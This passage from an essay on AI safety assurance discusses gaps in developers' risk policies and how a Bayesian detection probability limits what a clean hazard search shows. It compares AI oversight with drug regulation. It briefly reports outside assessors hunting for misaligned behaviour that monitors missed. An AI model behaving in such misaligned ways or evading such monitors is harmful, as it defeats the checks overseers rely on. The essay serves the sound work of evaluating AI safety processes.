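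Their best example is Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company undertook to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat model that represented substantial risk, which is a claim of completeness. In the same policy, Anthropic said that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that a low estimate of the risk from persuasion would be a good reason to leave it out, but a lack of understanding isn't. They are right, because poor understanding makes it harder to show that a risk is small. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework they reviewed, so the essay can't show what either company claims today.

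Collman and colleagues also object that the companies assess individual risks but never estimate the total. They want a figure that includes hazards nobody has identified, even if it starts as a guess, and note that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They point out that when attackers are determined, defending against 99% of the routes of attack can stop only 1% of the attacks, because attackers look for the undefended routes.

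A published figure would be useful because other people could dispute it, and a company that claimed a tiny risk from unknown hazards would have to explain how it knew. Evidence for any figure is hard to find, since the statistical methods don't estimate how harmful undiscovered hazards are. A developer could still publish a wide range and give its reasons. That would be more informative than saying nothing, which Collman and colleagues criticise, as long as nobody mistook the range for a measurement.

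### Does the certificate show only diligence?

A sceptic could say that the hospital manager's document certifies nothing except that her staff worked hard. To see how far this is true, let π be the chance, before the search, that the chatbot has a hazard of some particular kind. Let d be the chance that the search would find the hazard if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the hazard exists falls to

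π(1 − d)/(1 − πd).

Suppose the prior chance π that a hazard exists is 20%, and let d be the probability that the search finds the hazard if it exists. If d is 0.9, a clean search lowers the chance of a hazard to 2.4%. If d is 0.5, the chance falls only to about 11%, and if d is zero, it stays at 20% however long the staff search. Hours, qualifications and signatures matter only as evidence that d is high. The sceptic's complaint is justified whenever a certificate records effort without giving any reason to think that such effort finds hazards.

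People can collect evidence about d by planting a hazard and checking whether the search finds it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in their test of automated auditing. They can also give an old model to a team that doesn't know what later went wrong with it, and count how many of the known hazards the team finds. Suokas and Pyy did something similar for process plants. For AI this test is hard to keep fair, since the best-known failures are in the news and in the training data of any model that helps with the search.

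Outside assessors are another source of evidence about the process. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Each failure that METR finds and OpenAI missed would be direct evidence about OpenAI's search for failures.

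The arrangement has limits. Transluce has only six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish results about unreleased models. OpenAI describes the METR assessment as narrower than the one METR proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If METR finds little, that result will need the same supporting evidence about time, access and methods as OpenAI's own results.

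None of this gives a value of d for kinds of hazard that nobody has imagined, because people can't plant a hazard they haven't thought of. For those, the sceptic is right, and a certificate shows only diligence. The same is partly true of a HAZOP, but familiar designed systems have a long record, and regulators can compare decades of accidents with the methods meant to prevent them. Frontier models have no comparable record, although developers could begin one by noting whether the hazard behind each serious incident had been on their list. If 40 of 200 incidents came from unlisted hazards, developers would know that their searches had missed the hazards behind at least a fifth of the incidents.

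A record of diligence has some value even without an estimate of d. Someone who reads that the hospital's testers included no paediatrician can see a gap that the testers overlooked.

### A comparison with medicines

Drug regulators also deal with products that nobody can specify completely. Chemists know a drug's structure, but they can't deduce from it everything the drug will do in a human body, and regulators sometimes approve a drug before anyone fully understands how it works. Regulators rely on trials in which a company tests the drug on people with a particular condition, and they approve it for stated uses and doses. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

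Drug trials have the same statistical limits as tests of a chatbot, so a trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. Trials also often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug later. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on sale in the United States in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of a new use, preventing bowel polyps, showed that long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes. Approval meant that the evidence was good enough for the stated uses and that people would keep looking for hazards regulators didn't yet know about.

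Drug regulators use process evidence for limited purposes. Companies register a trial's plan in advance so that they can't change the measure of success after seeing the results. Inspectors check factories to make sure the tablets on sale match the ones in the trial. AI developers could likewise register the methods and thresholds of a hazard search before it starts, and prove that the model on sale is the version they tested.

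The comparison works well for the hospital, because answering adult inpatients' questions about their current prescriptions is much like a stated medical use. The hospital can test the model on a sample of such patients and observe the results. The comparison works less well for a general-purpose model, which would need a separate trial for each of thousands of uses. A drug also stays the same after approval, even if doctors prescribe it for an unapproved use, whereas people can give a model new capabilities by attaching tools or training it further.

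Surveillance is weaker for models too. The person harmed by a drug is usually the one who took it, and that person is likely to see a doctor, who can report the reaction. When a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. A regulator can also recall a drug from pharmacies, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The largest difference is how much harm can happen before anyone reacts. Surveillance works for medicines because most side effects appear one patient at a time, so regulators can act after the first few dozen reports. AI companies similarly release models and correct problems as they appear. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before leaving, argues in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* that this "guarantees periodic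 failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Monitoring after release can still limit the harm from a chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong dose, and it is probably how the hospital will find its thirteenth hazard. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, the first report might come too late.
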